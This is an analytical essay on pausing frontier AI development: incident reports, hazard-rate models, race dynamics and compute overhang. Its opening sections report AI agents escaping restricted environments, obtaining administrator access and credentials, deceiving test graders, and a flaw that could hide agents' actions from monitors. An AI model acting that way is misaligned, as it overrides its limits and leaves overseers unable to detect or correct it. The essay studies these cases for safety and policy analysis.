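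In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses they found, and resumed on 1 October.

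OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case in which a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, after earlier tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Limited internal use can therefore reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it, although the Hugging Face attack shows that a model can do harm outside a company before its release.

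The incidents were only part of the reason for the August pause. OpenAI had also found preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity abilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic said much the same about its six-week delay. So it is hard to say how much of the industry's restraint came from the incidents.

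On the pessimistic reading, people mostly discovered these incidents after the fact, and the damage was small because the agents happened to be using their access to look for test answers. They had gained administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems and obtained production credentials. Agents with a more destructive aim could have done much more damage before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening.

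This seems right about the damage. A burglar who gets into a bank vault and takes only a pen has not shown that the vault is secure. But it counts in OpenAI's favour that the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, including their attempts to deceive the people marking the test. OpenAI later ran the review system from its public products on some of the records and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. That points to a gap in monitoring, which a company can fix more easily than it can detect a model that leaves no evidence.

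Later models may misbehave less openly. METR found Sol's visible cheating reassuring, because staff who could detect it would probably detect more serious misbehaviour too. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. In October METR and the research organisation Redwood Research reported that, in a review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to the Straits Times, OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

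The record of 2026 gives only limited grounds for confidence that danger would be noticed in time. OpenAI acted quickly once people with authority understood that something serious had happened, but they did not understand this until after the harm, despite several earlier signs. Responding this late may be tolerable when people can recover from the harm, because each incident leads to better monitoring, but it offers little protection if the first serious failure is one they cannot recover from.

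Governments may need even stronger evidence than companies do. In an interview with Nautilus, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote a proposal for a ten-year pause, suggested that policymakers might quickly change their minds if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. A policy conditional on such an event would begin only after a disaster. The proposal would also take time to work, because factories would have to start making a different type of chip.

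### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Outsiders can't yet work out what share of incidents OpenAI's monitoring catches. METR and Redwood's review of the Hugging Face attack covered only about a week, on terms that OpenAI set. A complete list of incidents would help if it gave the date each one began, the date someone noticed it, and whether that person worked for the developer. Representative Greg Casar has asked OpenAI how often its models gained unauthorised internet access. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for every case in which agents escaped containment and acted without authorisation, after Time quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally.

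Even a complete list of known incidents would leave out those that nobody noticed. Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then see what share of a second catch already has marks. Investigators could compare the incidents a developer found with those that outsiders found independently. If the developer found *a* incidents, outsiders found *b*, and *c* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

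*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*.

Suppose a developer found 60 incidents and outsiders found 20. If 15 of the outsiders' 20 were also on the developer's list, the estimated total would be about 80, and the developer would have caught three-quarters of them. If only five were on its list, the estimated total would be about 240, and the developer would have caught a quarter. The estimate of the share caught would be too high if both groups tended to find the same conspicuous incidents, such as those that leave posts on public websites.

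Investigators can avoid part of that problem by staging misbehaviour themselves and counting how often the monitors catch it. OpenAI made a start with an exercise in September, and said it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out harder routes. Outside evaluators could choose the staged cases without telling the staff on duty, and measure how long they take to stop the activity. The results would show whether OpenAI meets its 30-minute targets when staff aren't expecting a test.

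Repeating the exercise with each new model would also help with METR's worry about models that seem to behave better. Suppose reported misbehaviour halves from one model to the next. If monitors still catch nearly all the staged cases, including some where a model has been trained to hide its actions, the improvement is probably real. If they catch far fewer than before, the drop in reports may mean only that the new model is better at avoiding detection, and a developer relying on those reports should stop before training a stronger one.

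## How much safety a delay buys

Pausing in time helps only if something gets safer during the pause. How much safer depends on how dangerous existing models are during the pause and on safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

Hazards add up over time. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, a year brings a cumulative hazard, *H*, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe in that year is

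*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*),

or about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 because a catastrophe in March leaves nothing for another one to destroy in July.

### Two sources of danger

State hazard is the danger per month of operating a model, because a model that runs longer has more chances to do something disastrous. Step hazard is the danger per advance in capability, because each advance means training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and notes that Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

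A developer who takes twice as long to reach a given level of ability still goes through the same steps, so the total step hazard doesn't change. But the developer spends twice as many months with each model, which doubles the total state hazard.

Suppose that existing models carry a hazard of 0.001 a month and that training the next model adds 0.05. The table compares the total hazard under three plans up to the end of that training.

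| Plan | Hazard while waiting | Hazard from the step | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the step now | 0 | 0.050 | 4.9% |
| Wait a year without safety research | 0.012 | 0.050 | 6.0% |
| Wait a year while research removes 5% of the hazard each month | 0.009 | 0.027 | 3.5% |

The pause without safety research only adds a year of exposure to existing models, because the same step still follows. A permanent halt would avoid the step, but after 50 months the existing models would have posed as much total danger as the step. If their state hazard is close to zero, this exposure matters very little.

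### A ceiling and a deadline

In a November 2026 working paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan works out when a government can keep two promises about AI development. The first is that the hazard rate will stay below a ceiling. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra and simulations, and writes that he checked all the output.

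The model covers the period between an automated coder, which can do all of a company's software engineering, and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The company's compute doubles every six months. The company uses 45 percent of it to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research.

Capability research produces stronger models, which then speed up that research. Safety research produces knowledge that protects against every later model. In simplified notation,

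hazard rate = (*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*).

Here *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* is how much capability the company gains each month, and *S* is its stock of safety knowledge. Both *h* and *k* rise as models get stronger. The hazard rate halves each time *S* grows by about 0.69.

The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured them. It estimated a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if AI development went ahead at full speed, and thought a system of outside risk assessments could cut this to about 40 percent. It also estimated that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

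Gan calculates his figure for safety productivity from the two probabilities. He treats the 40 percent outcome as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share of compute. For the pause to have that effect, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. This figure, the most important in the scenario, therefore depends on two guessed probabilities and on the assumption that the pause accounts for the difference between them.

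### Working the scenario

Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, so the hazard has to fall by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings.

Moving all the compute into safety research gives that research 20 times its usual amount but makes it only about 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no compute of its own and that the rest brings diminishing returns. At that speed each halving takes 2.9 months, so 5.8 halvings take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 that development would take anyway plus the 12-month delay that the government allows.

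If safety research is half as productive as he assumes, the same work takes about 34 months and the government can't keep both promises. The table shows the results for other levels of productivity.

| Safety productivity, compared with the assumed level | Months per halving | Minimum months needed | Can the government keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.9 | 17 | Yes |
| Three-quarters | 3.9 | 23 | Yes |
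| Three-fifths | 4.9 | 29 | Unknown |
| Half | 5.9 | 34 | No |
| A quarter | 11.8 | 69 | No |

These minimum times assume that all compute goes to safety, which would leave none for building the stronger models. A workable plan needs more time, so the third row is uncertain. No plan can succeed if productivity is below 57 percent of the assumed level, and Gan found one that succeeds at 69 percent or above.

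In that plan, the company spends a year using all its compute for safety research. It then follows the original development path, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it to go as fast as it would have with 50 percent a year earlier. Safety research gets the rest, and customers get nothing until month 30.

At the full assumed productivity, the plan would leave a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At 69 percent of that productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance. Comparing this 8 percent with the 75 percent makes the plan look a little worse than it is, because the 75 percent assumes full productivity.

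The plan leaves customers without service for two and a half years, so they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years. Over five years, they lose only 13 percent, because in the model, full service then resumes and growing compute makes the later years far more valuable.

A plan that gives up less value works if the government can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed. The company spends seven and a half months on safety alone, then gives 39 percent of its compute to customers while it catches up. This reduces five-year value by 4.1 percent and two-year value by about half, and leaves an 8 percent risk.

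### What the promises leave out

A ceiling on the monthly hazard rate can still allow a high total risk. Staying at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The plans above do much better because their hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time. A government that wants to limit the total risk should cap it directly.

A ceiling can increase the total risk when safety research is weak. Gan simulated a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling. When safety research was half as productive as assumed and the full-speed risk was still 75 percent, the delay grew from 12 months to 25 and the total risk rose by 6.6 percentage points, because the company faced a lower hazard for many more months. A rule that reserved 25 percent of compute for safety and limited capability research to 7.7 percent kept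 the delay at 12 months. It lowered the risk by about 15 percentage points even when safety research was a quarter as productive as assumed.

Many people will find a 75 percent chance of catastrophe implausibly high, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. He reran the scenario with a 5 percent risk at full speed and got the same productivity limits, but only because he lowered the ceiling in proportion, from 0.0492 to 0.0018. The limits depend on the proportion by which the hazard has to fall, not on its starting level.

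His assumption that compute keeps growing is harder to defend. In the model, a company's compute grows 32-fold over 30 months in which it serves no customers, so investors or a government would have to pay for the growth. The cheaper plan is more believable because customers return after seven and a half months, but it needs safety research to be more productive.

The early research must also still apply to much stronger models. If half of the knowledge no longer applies by the end of the year-long plan, safety research must be slightly more productive than Gan assumes for the plan to work. Irving expects a "phase shift" beyond human intelligence, which would make such a loss likely and could make it much larger than half.

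### When faster progress is safer

Some economists argue that delay can increase the total danger even when the technology is dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a hazard rate that depends only on the current level of technology. If every future level is dangerous enough, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress. If technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress shortens the dangerous period.

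Suppose the world has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total chance is 39 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total chance is 22 percent. If progress stops partway through, the danger continues and a catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the world might become safer. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and then fall. They show that this can happen even under a planner who cares little about the distant future, provided the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

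All of this concerns state hazard. For step hazard, suppose that the danger per year is proportional to speed raised to the power *ζ*. Faster progress also shortens the time each step takes, so the total danger from a given advance is proportional to

speed^(*ζ* − 1).

If *ζ* is 1, speed doesn't affect the danger. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the danger, and if it is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the danger by about 30 percent. Nobody knows what *ζ* is for AI. Amodei's worry that AI could improve faster than people can understand it amounts to a claim that *ζ* is above 1.

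A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth can increase step hazard. This may limit the safest rate, but that rate stays above zero if existing technology carries any state hazard.

This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress forever, but it is much less useful against a pause in AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider speeding up all technology at once, and they accept that holding back dangerous technologies while advancing protective ones may well be safer. Their strongest results also assume governments regulate risk well. They write that the paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

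*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the danger from AI with the dangers that AI might remove. For example, superintelligence could reduce the risk from engineered diseases, so delaying it would leave people exposed for longer. A delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers, and to raise it otherwise.

Suppose that other causes carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year and that superintelligence would remove this risk. Delaying superintelligence by ten years then adds about 1 percentage point of risk. If AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, safety researchers need to remove about a tenth of that danger in those ten years to make the delay worthwhile. If AI's risk is 0.5 percent, the delay isn't worthwhile even if they remove all of that risk.

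### Whose deaths count

People also die of old age and disease during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the point of view of people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

Suppose someone expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 if they survive its launch. If only the expected number of years matters, launching it is better for them unless it has more than a 96 percent chance of killing them.

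Discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk to about 30 percent if the same person values each year 3 percent less than the year before. At that rate, 40 years are worth about 23 years at full value, and 1,000 years are worth only about 33. The models in Bostrom's paper include discounting, differences in quality of life, and extra years that matter less to people who already have many. Bostrom also finds that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching sooner.

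A good bet today may be a better one next year, if safety research is making progress. A simplified calculation, which is not Bostrom's own, shows how long to wait. Suppose that superintelligence would end ordinary deaths, which take about 0.75 percent of people each year, and that launching it now has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. To save as many living people as possible, developers should wait until the risk, *p*, has fallen to the point where

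*p* / (1 − *p*) = *m* / *r*.

Here *m* is the yearly death rate and *r* is the rate at which safety research lowers the risk. Above that point, another year of research saves more people than die of ordinary causes that year.

| Fall in the risk each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | None |
| 5% | 13% | 9 years |
| 10% | 7% | 10 years |
| 50% | 1% | 4 years |

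It makes sense to wait longest when safety research moves at a moderate speed, because slow research makes waiting pointless and very fast research soon makes it unnecessary. Like Gan's results, the length of the wait depends on how productive safety research is. Here, misjudging that productivity could lead people to wait ten years when they should have waited four, or not at all.

The best wait is longer if the aim is for humanity to survive, because ordinary deaths then no longer count against waiting and only the risk of extinction from other causes does. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year and research removes 10 percent of AI's risk each year, the best wait grows from 10 years to 29.

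In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is one of the people whose interests Bostrom counts, and he fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom asks readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he set aside the question of which date would minimise existential risk. Bostrom apparently also replied in the comments that he wouldn't argue that the paper's point of view is the correct one.

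So the paper can't settle whether to pause, but it identifies a real disagreement. Two people can agree on every probability and still choose dates decades apart if one counts future generations and the other counts only living people.

Binder's model shows a similar divide. Accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but selfish people who cared about their own survival would accept more. Better safety methods might therefore encourage such people to take a gamble they would otherwise have refused.

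If the benefit of AI is wealth instead of longer life, the extinction risk worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) measures this with a number, *θ*. When *θ* is above 1, a planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. At *θ* = 2, for example, raising income from 1 to 10 adds nine times as much welfare as raising it from 10 to infinity. When *θ* is 1 or less, the planner accepts much more risk.

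| Work | Whose lives count | Discounting | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Puts no value on lives; reports the risk and the loss of services separately | 3 percent a year, for services only | Loss of control of AI, through both state and step hazard |
| Bostrom | People alive today | Included in some models | Superintelligence, and ordinary deaths during the wait |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Humanity as a whole, over the long term | Any rate the planner chooses | Technology in general |

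### Pausing early or late

Bostrom and Gan both see value in a pause but differ on when it should come. Bostrom's advice for many of the cases he considered, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) summarises Bostrom's advice as saying that a pause at the very end might make sense but would be risky.

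Gan works out what a month of waiting is worth at each point in the 18 months, if the company afterwards continues at its old pace. In simplified notation,

value of a month = *m* × *A* − *w*.

Here *m* is the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of running the current model during that month. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is about 0.002, so a month's delay removes about 0.117 of cumulative hazard on net. Later, less hazard remains and the current model is more dangerous to keep running. With safety research at its usual share, waiting does more harm than good after about month 16.

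This leaves out possible advantages of later research. Researchers may learn more from stronger models, and those lessons may be more useful for the final models. The table shows the effect of a 12-month pause when the company moves its capability compute into safety. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent in every row.

| Productivity of safety research on the final models | Early knowledge that still applies to them | Best month to pause | Risk after pausing at the start | Risk after pausing in the best month |
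|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting is clearly worthwhile only when both advantages are present, and even then it lowers the risk by just 3 percentage points. Pausing too late is much worse, because at full speed three-quarters of the risk comes in the last three months. At the final hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

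Aiming for a late pause also requires knowing how close the danger is. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. When measurements are this poor, it seems well worth giving up 3 percentage points to make sure the pause doesn't come too late.

A government that also wants a ceiling on monthly hazard may have less choice about when to pause. Under the assumptions in the last row and a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause yields too little knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one starts after the hazard has already passed the ceiling. At the scenario's own ceiling of 0.0492, no 12-month pause of this kind works.

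The 18 months begin with an automated coder, which the AI Futures Project doesn't expect until mid-2027 or later, so the results on pausing "early" don't show that developers should have paused in 2023 or should pause today. In the formula's terms, Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter is that *m* was tiny. But *w* was tiny too, so waiting carried almost no danger, and the main objection to a pause then is that people would have lost out by getting AI's benefits later.

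An early pause can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing, provided the company keeps adding chips during the pause. It can then pass through the most dangerous levels more quickly afterwards, which reduces state hazard. Gan finds that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by about 4.7 percentage points, while one that starts after month 12.8 would raise it. This assumes that *ζ* is 1. If rapid progress is dangerous in itself, the sudden jump after the pause could easily cancel the gain.

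### Measuring safety productivity

Researchers can measure safety productivity by counting less serious failures in staged tests, though not by counting catastrophes. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 8 of every 1,000 tests, and after six months of safety research it does so in 4. At that rate of one halving every six months, 5.8 halvings would take about 35 months, longer than the scenario's 30-month limit.

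It takes many tests to detect that a rare failure has become rarer. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from one failure in 1,000 tests to one in 2,000, researchers would need roughly 47,000 tests before the change and as many after it. Computers can run that many. To detect the same halving in a failure that happens once in a million tests, researchers would need about 47 million tests each time, and failures that rare may matter most.

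Researchers also need to know how much of their work carries over to stronger models. They could test this by developing a method on one model and applying it unchanged to the next. If the method prevents 90 percent of failures on the first model and 70 percent on the second, it goes from 3.3 halvings of the failure rate to 1.7, so about half of the protection is lost. In Gan's scenario, a loss of that size would make the year-long plan fail at the assumed productivity.

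The August study of automated safety research is a start, since its methods carried over to somewhat larger models, but the agents knew which failures to fix. In a harder test, outside evaluators would train a fault into a model without telling the safety team what it was, then measure whether the team's general methods made the fault less common. This would give some idea of how well the research protects against dangers nobody has thought of.

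To give a guarantee, the government has to plan for the lowest productivity of safety research that it can't rule out. Suppose the best estimate equals Gan's assumed level, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 times that level. The government then has to plan for 0.5, and can't keep both promises. If better tests narrowed the range to between 0.75 and 1.25, it could keep both, even though safety research was no more productive than before.

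## What rivals do during a pause, and what happens when it ends

In Gan's scenario, the government can allow a 12-month delay because a rival would need about a year to catch up. If the rival needed only four months, it would have the strongest models for the remaining eight, and it might be less careful with them. How long anyone can pause without losing the lead therefore depends on who else pauses and how far behind the others are.

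### How far ahead the leaders are

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the frontier. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, so Epoch's estimate is hard to reconcile with the top of Amodei's range.

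All these estimates describe how far behind the followers are while the leader keeps moving. If a leader with a lead of *L* months stops for *P* months, and its rival continues at a fraction *r* of its usual pace, the remaining lead is

*L* − *r* × *P*.

The table assumes that the rival doesn't slow down, so *r* is 1. The three-month lead illustrates the small gap between leading American companies.

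| Lead at the start | After six weeks | After six months | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months | Rival 3 months ahead | Rival 9 months ahead |
| 4 months | 2.5 months | Rival 2 months ahead | Rival 8 months ahead |
| 8 months | 6.5 months | 2 months | Rival 4 months ahead |
| 12 months | 10.5 months | 6 months | Level |

A follower that has been copying the leader may slow down when there is nothing new to copy. If it started eight months behind and moved at half its usual pace, it would still be two months behind after a year's pause. But a follower that steals the leader's model catches up at once. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Security work of this kind makes theft harder, which protects the lead as well as the public.

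### When one company stops

Google and OpenAI kept introducing new models during Anthropic's six-week delay. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented Astra as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), its fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

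OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of multi-step professional work. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* adds that it did so at 5 percent of the cost, and that OpenAI released it less than two months after dropping GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that it was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach "High" on the company's measure of how much a model can speed up AI research.

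Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, attributed Google's faster releases to AI that helps develop later models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. So one of Anthropic's main rivals was speeding up through the same process that Amodei wants to slow down.

None of this shows that rivals took advantage of the delay. Amodei announced it on 30 November, after all three releases, and developers need months to prepare a model. The delay affects a model that Anthropic had not yet begun to train, so Anthropic would lose ground to competitors only later, if at all. A second measure could set it back sooner. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse,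 and that some launches slipped as a result.

A pause by one company does little directly to reduce the danger from the others. If five companies were equally likely to cause a catastrophe, stopping one would remove about a fifth of the danger, or less if its customers switched to the other four and their money helped those companies move faster. The larger benefit would come from rivals pausing too. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic wants other companies to delay their models as well.

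Amodei calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says that rivals almost always become more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay, because giving evaluators desks and laptops is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a training run. Amodei also concedes that the approach works better for a company in the lead. A company that pauses until others overtake it therefore loses some of the influence it meant to exert by pausing.

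### When one country stops

If the American government stopped every American developer, the main competitors would be Chinese, and they might have trouble keeping up their pace. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley who co-wrote the proposal for a ten-year pause, told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone. If he is right, Chinese developers could match the best existing American models within months but still struggle to go much further, at least until they had more chips.

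His co-author Wesley Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, and that this might interest China in joining. If China did not join, a four-month pause would still leave the United States four months ahead if it had started with an eight-month lead, but would use up a four-month lead entirely. Estimates of the lead range from four to 12 months, so the government would have to guess whether it would still be ahead after the pause.

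A national pause could also push work abroad. Researchers might move, or stay at home and rent data centres in countries without a pause, and those least worried about safety would probably be the most willing to do so. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to keep, would limit this, but they can't stop researchers from taking their knowledge abroad.

### Why a close race is more dangerous

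*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition makes AI developers less careful. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress is *c* − *s*. The team with the most progress builds powerful AI first, and its chance of causing a disaster is 1 − *s*.

Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

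Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The follower will overtake if the first amount is larger, which happens when *s* is above Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore take precautions only up to

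*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if that is smaller. A leader that is far ahead can be as careful as it likes, while one that is barely ahead can afford almost no precautions.

The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from the model's equations when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
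|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the danger and, surprisingly, so can more information. If a team doesn't know how close its rivals are, cutting safety too little could lose it a winnable race, while cutting too much could risk disaster needlessly. Once teams know the race is close, the leader knows it can't be careful and stay ahead.

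Knowing more about rivals sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. If capabilities lie between 0 and 1 and *e* is 0.5, the risk falls from 56 percent when teams know only their own capability to 42 percent when they know everyone's, because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful. The risk is still lowest when no team knows any capability, including its own.

In the model, only one team can win, and the teams choose their level of safety once and can't make agreements. Even so, the model fits Anthropic's decision not to pause without a significant lead. It also gives reason for caution about plans to publish how close each company is to some dangerous ability. Proof that a rival has stopped training is different, because a leader with that proof no longer needs to hurry.

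### Stopping together

If every major developer stops at once, nobody has to give up a lead. The difficulty is getting them to agree and keep their word. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper that he wrote with AI assistance, sets out five conditions under which sensible choices by each party produce a result that is bad for all of them:

- There are several independent parties.
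- Each party's choice can harm the others.
- Racing pays better for each party, whatever the others do.
- All of them would be better off if they all held back.
- Agreements are hard to enforce.

Dasdan argues that AI meets all five, and that it is harder to control than nuclear weapons because it has both civilian and military uses, costs less to enter and is harder to verify. His main example is the Russia-Ukraine war, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But two countries already at war had unusually little reason to hold back.

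The third condition is the doubtful one for AI, because whoever wins the race may also die of the result. Suppose that a country would gain 100 units from building superintelligence first and would lose 900 if it ended in catastrophe, and that a shared pause is worth zero. Racing while the other side pauses is worth

100 × (1 − *p*) − 900 × *p*,

where *p* is the chance of catastrophe. This is negative when *p* is above 10 percent, so a country that believed the risk was 20 percent would rather keep to a shared pause than cheat on it. If it expected its rival to race, though, pausing would no longer protect it, and it might decide to race as well. Two such countries don't need to trust or like each other, but each has to be able to see that the other has stopped.

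The ten-year proposal that Holliday and Fithian study assumes this situation, in which the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can verify that the other is doing so. The proposal has little to offer if either government thinks the danger is well below the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile.

### The jump when training resumes

During a pause in training, factories can go on making chips, and researchers can go on finding ways to get more out of each one. Suppose that over a year-long pause the hardware available for a training run grows fourfold and methods become three times as efficient. The first run after the pause could then use 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of the last run before it. This build-up of unused hardware and methods is called the overhang.

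Effective compute would have grown just as much without the pause, so the overhang removes the intermediate steps but doesn't make AI more capable than it would have been by that date. Without the pause, a company that trained a new model every four months would have increased its effective compute about 2.3-fold three times, and could have tested each model before starting the next. After the pause, it could make the full 12-fold increase in a single step.

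Although developers could still forecast the model's average loss fairly well from far smaller models, that would make particular abilities harder to predict. GPT-3's accuracy at three-digit addition jumped between two versions that differed about 13-fold in compute, so one step of this size can take a model from mostly failing at a task to mostly succeeding.

The size of the step would be uncertain too. If hardware grew between three- and fivefold and methods improved between two- and sixfold, the first run could use from six to 30 times the earlier compute. Methods might well improve more slowly than usual, because researchers couldn't test them on a frontier model.

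Developers could recover much of the missing information by training a series of smaller models with the new methods before attempting a large one. This would take time, and a company that knew its rivals were restarting on the same day would be tempted to skip it. So a pause that ends all at once, with no limit on the first training run, probably makes progress less predictable than no pause would. With a limit, the effect could be small.

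Short delays produce small overhangs. If effective compute grows 12-fold in a year, it grows by about a third in six weeks, so the run that Anthropic postponed from November to January could be that much larger than planned. Moving staff out of capability research would reduce the increase somewhat.

### Limiting the overhang

The overhang shrinks if a pause covers more than training.

| What stops for a year | Growth in effective compute |
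|---|---|
| Training only | 12-fold |
| Training and research into methods | 4-fold |
| Training and growth in hardware | 3-fold |
| All of these | None |

Stopping hardware growth means limiting chip production, which affects many more businesses than a ban on a few training runs. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include production caps in their proposed "Compute Pause Button". Governments would also keep a register of chips, check who buys them, and require hardware that blocks training runs above a set size. Al Ramiah and colleagues think all these parts have to work together, and concede that some of the hardware isn't ready.

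Limiting research is harder, since a better method can begin as an idea on a whiteboard. The 2025 draft agreement would still restrict some research. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts keep lowering the compute limit as methods improve. They would use a broad set of tests to see how little compute a model needs to match the previous best. If it needed a third as much, they could cut the limit by two-thirds. This would keep the limit meaningful during a pause, but developers could still use the better methods once the pause ended.

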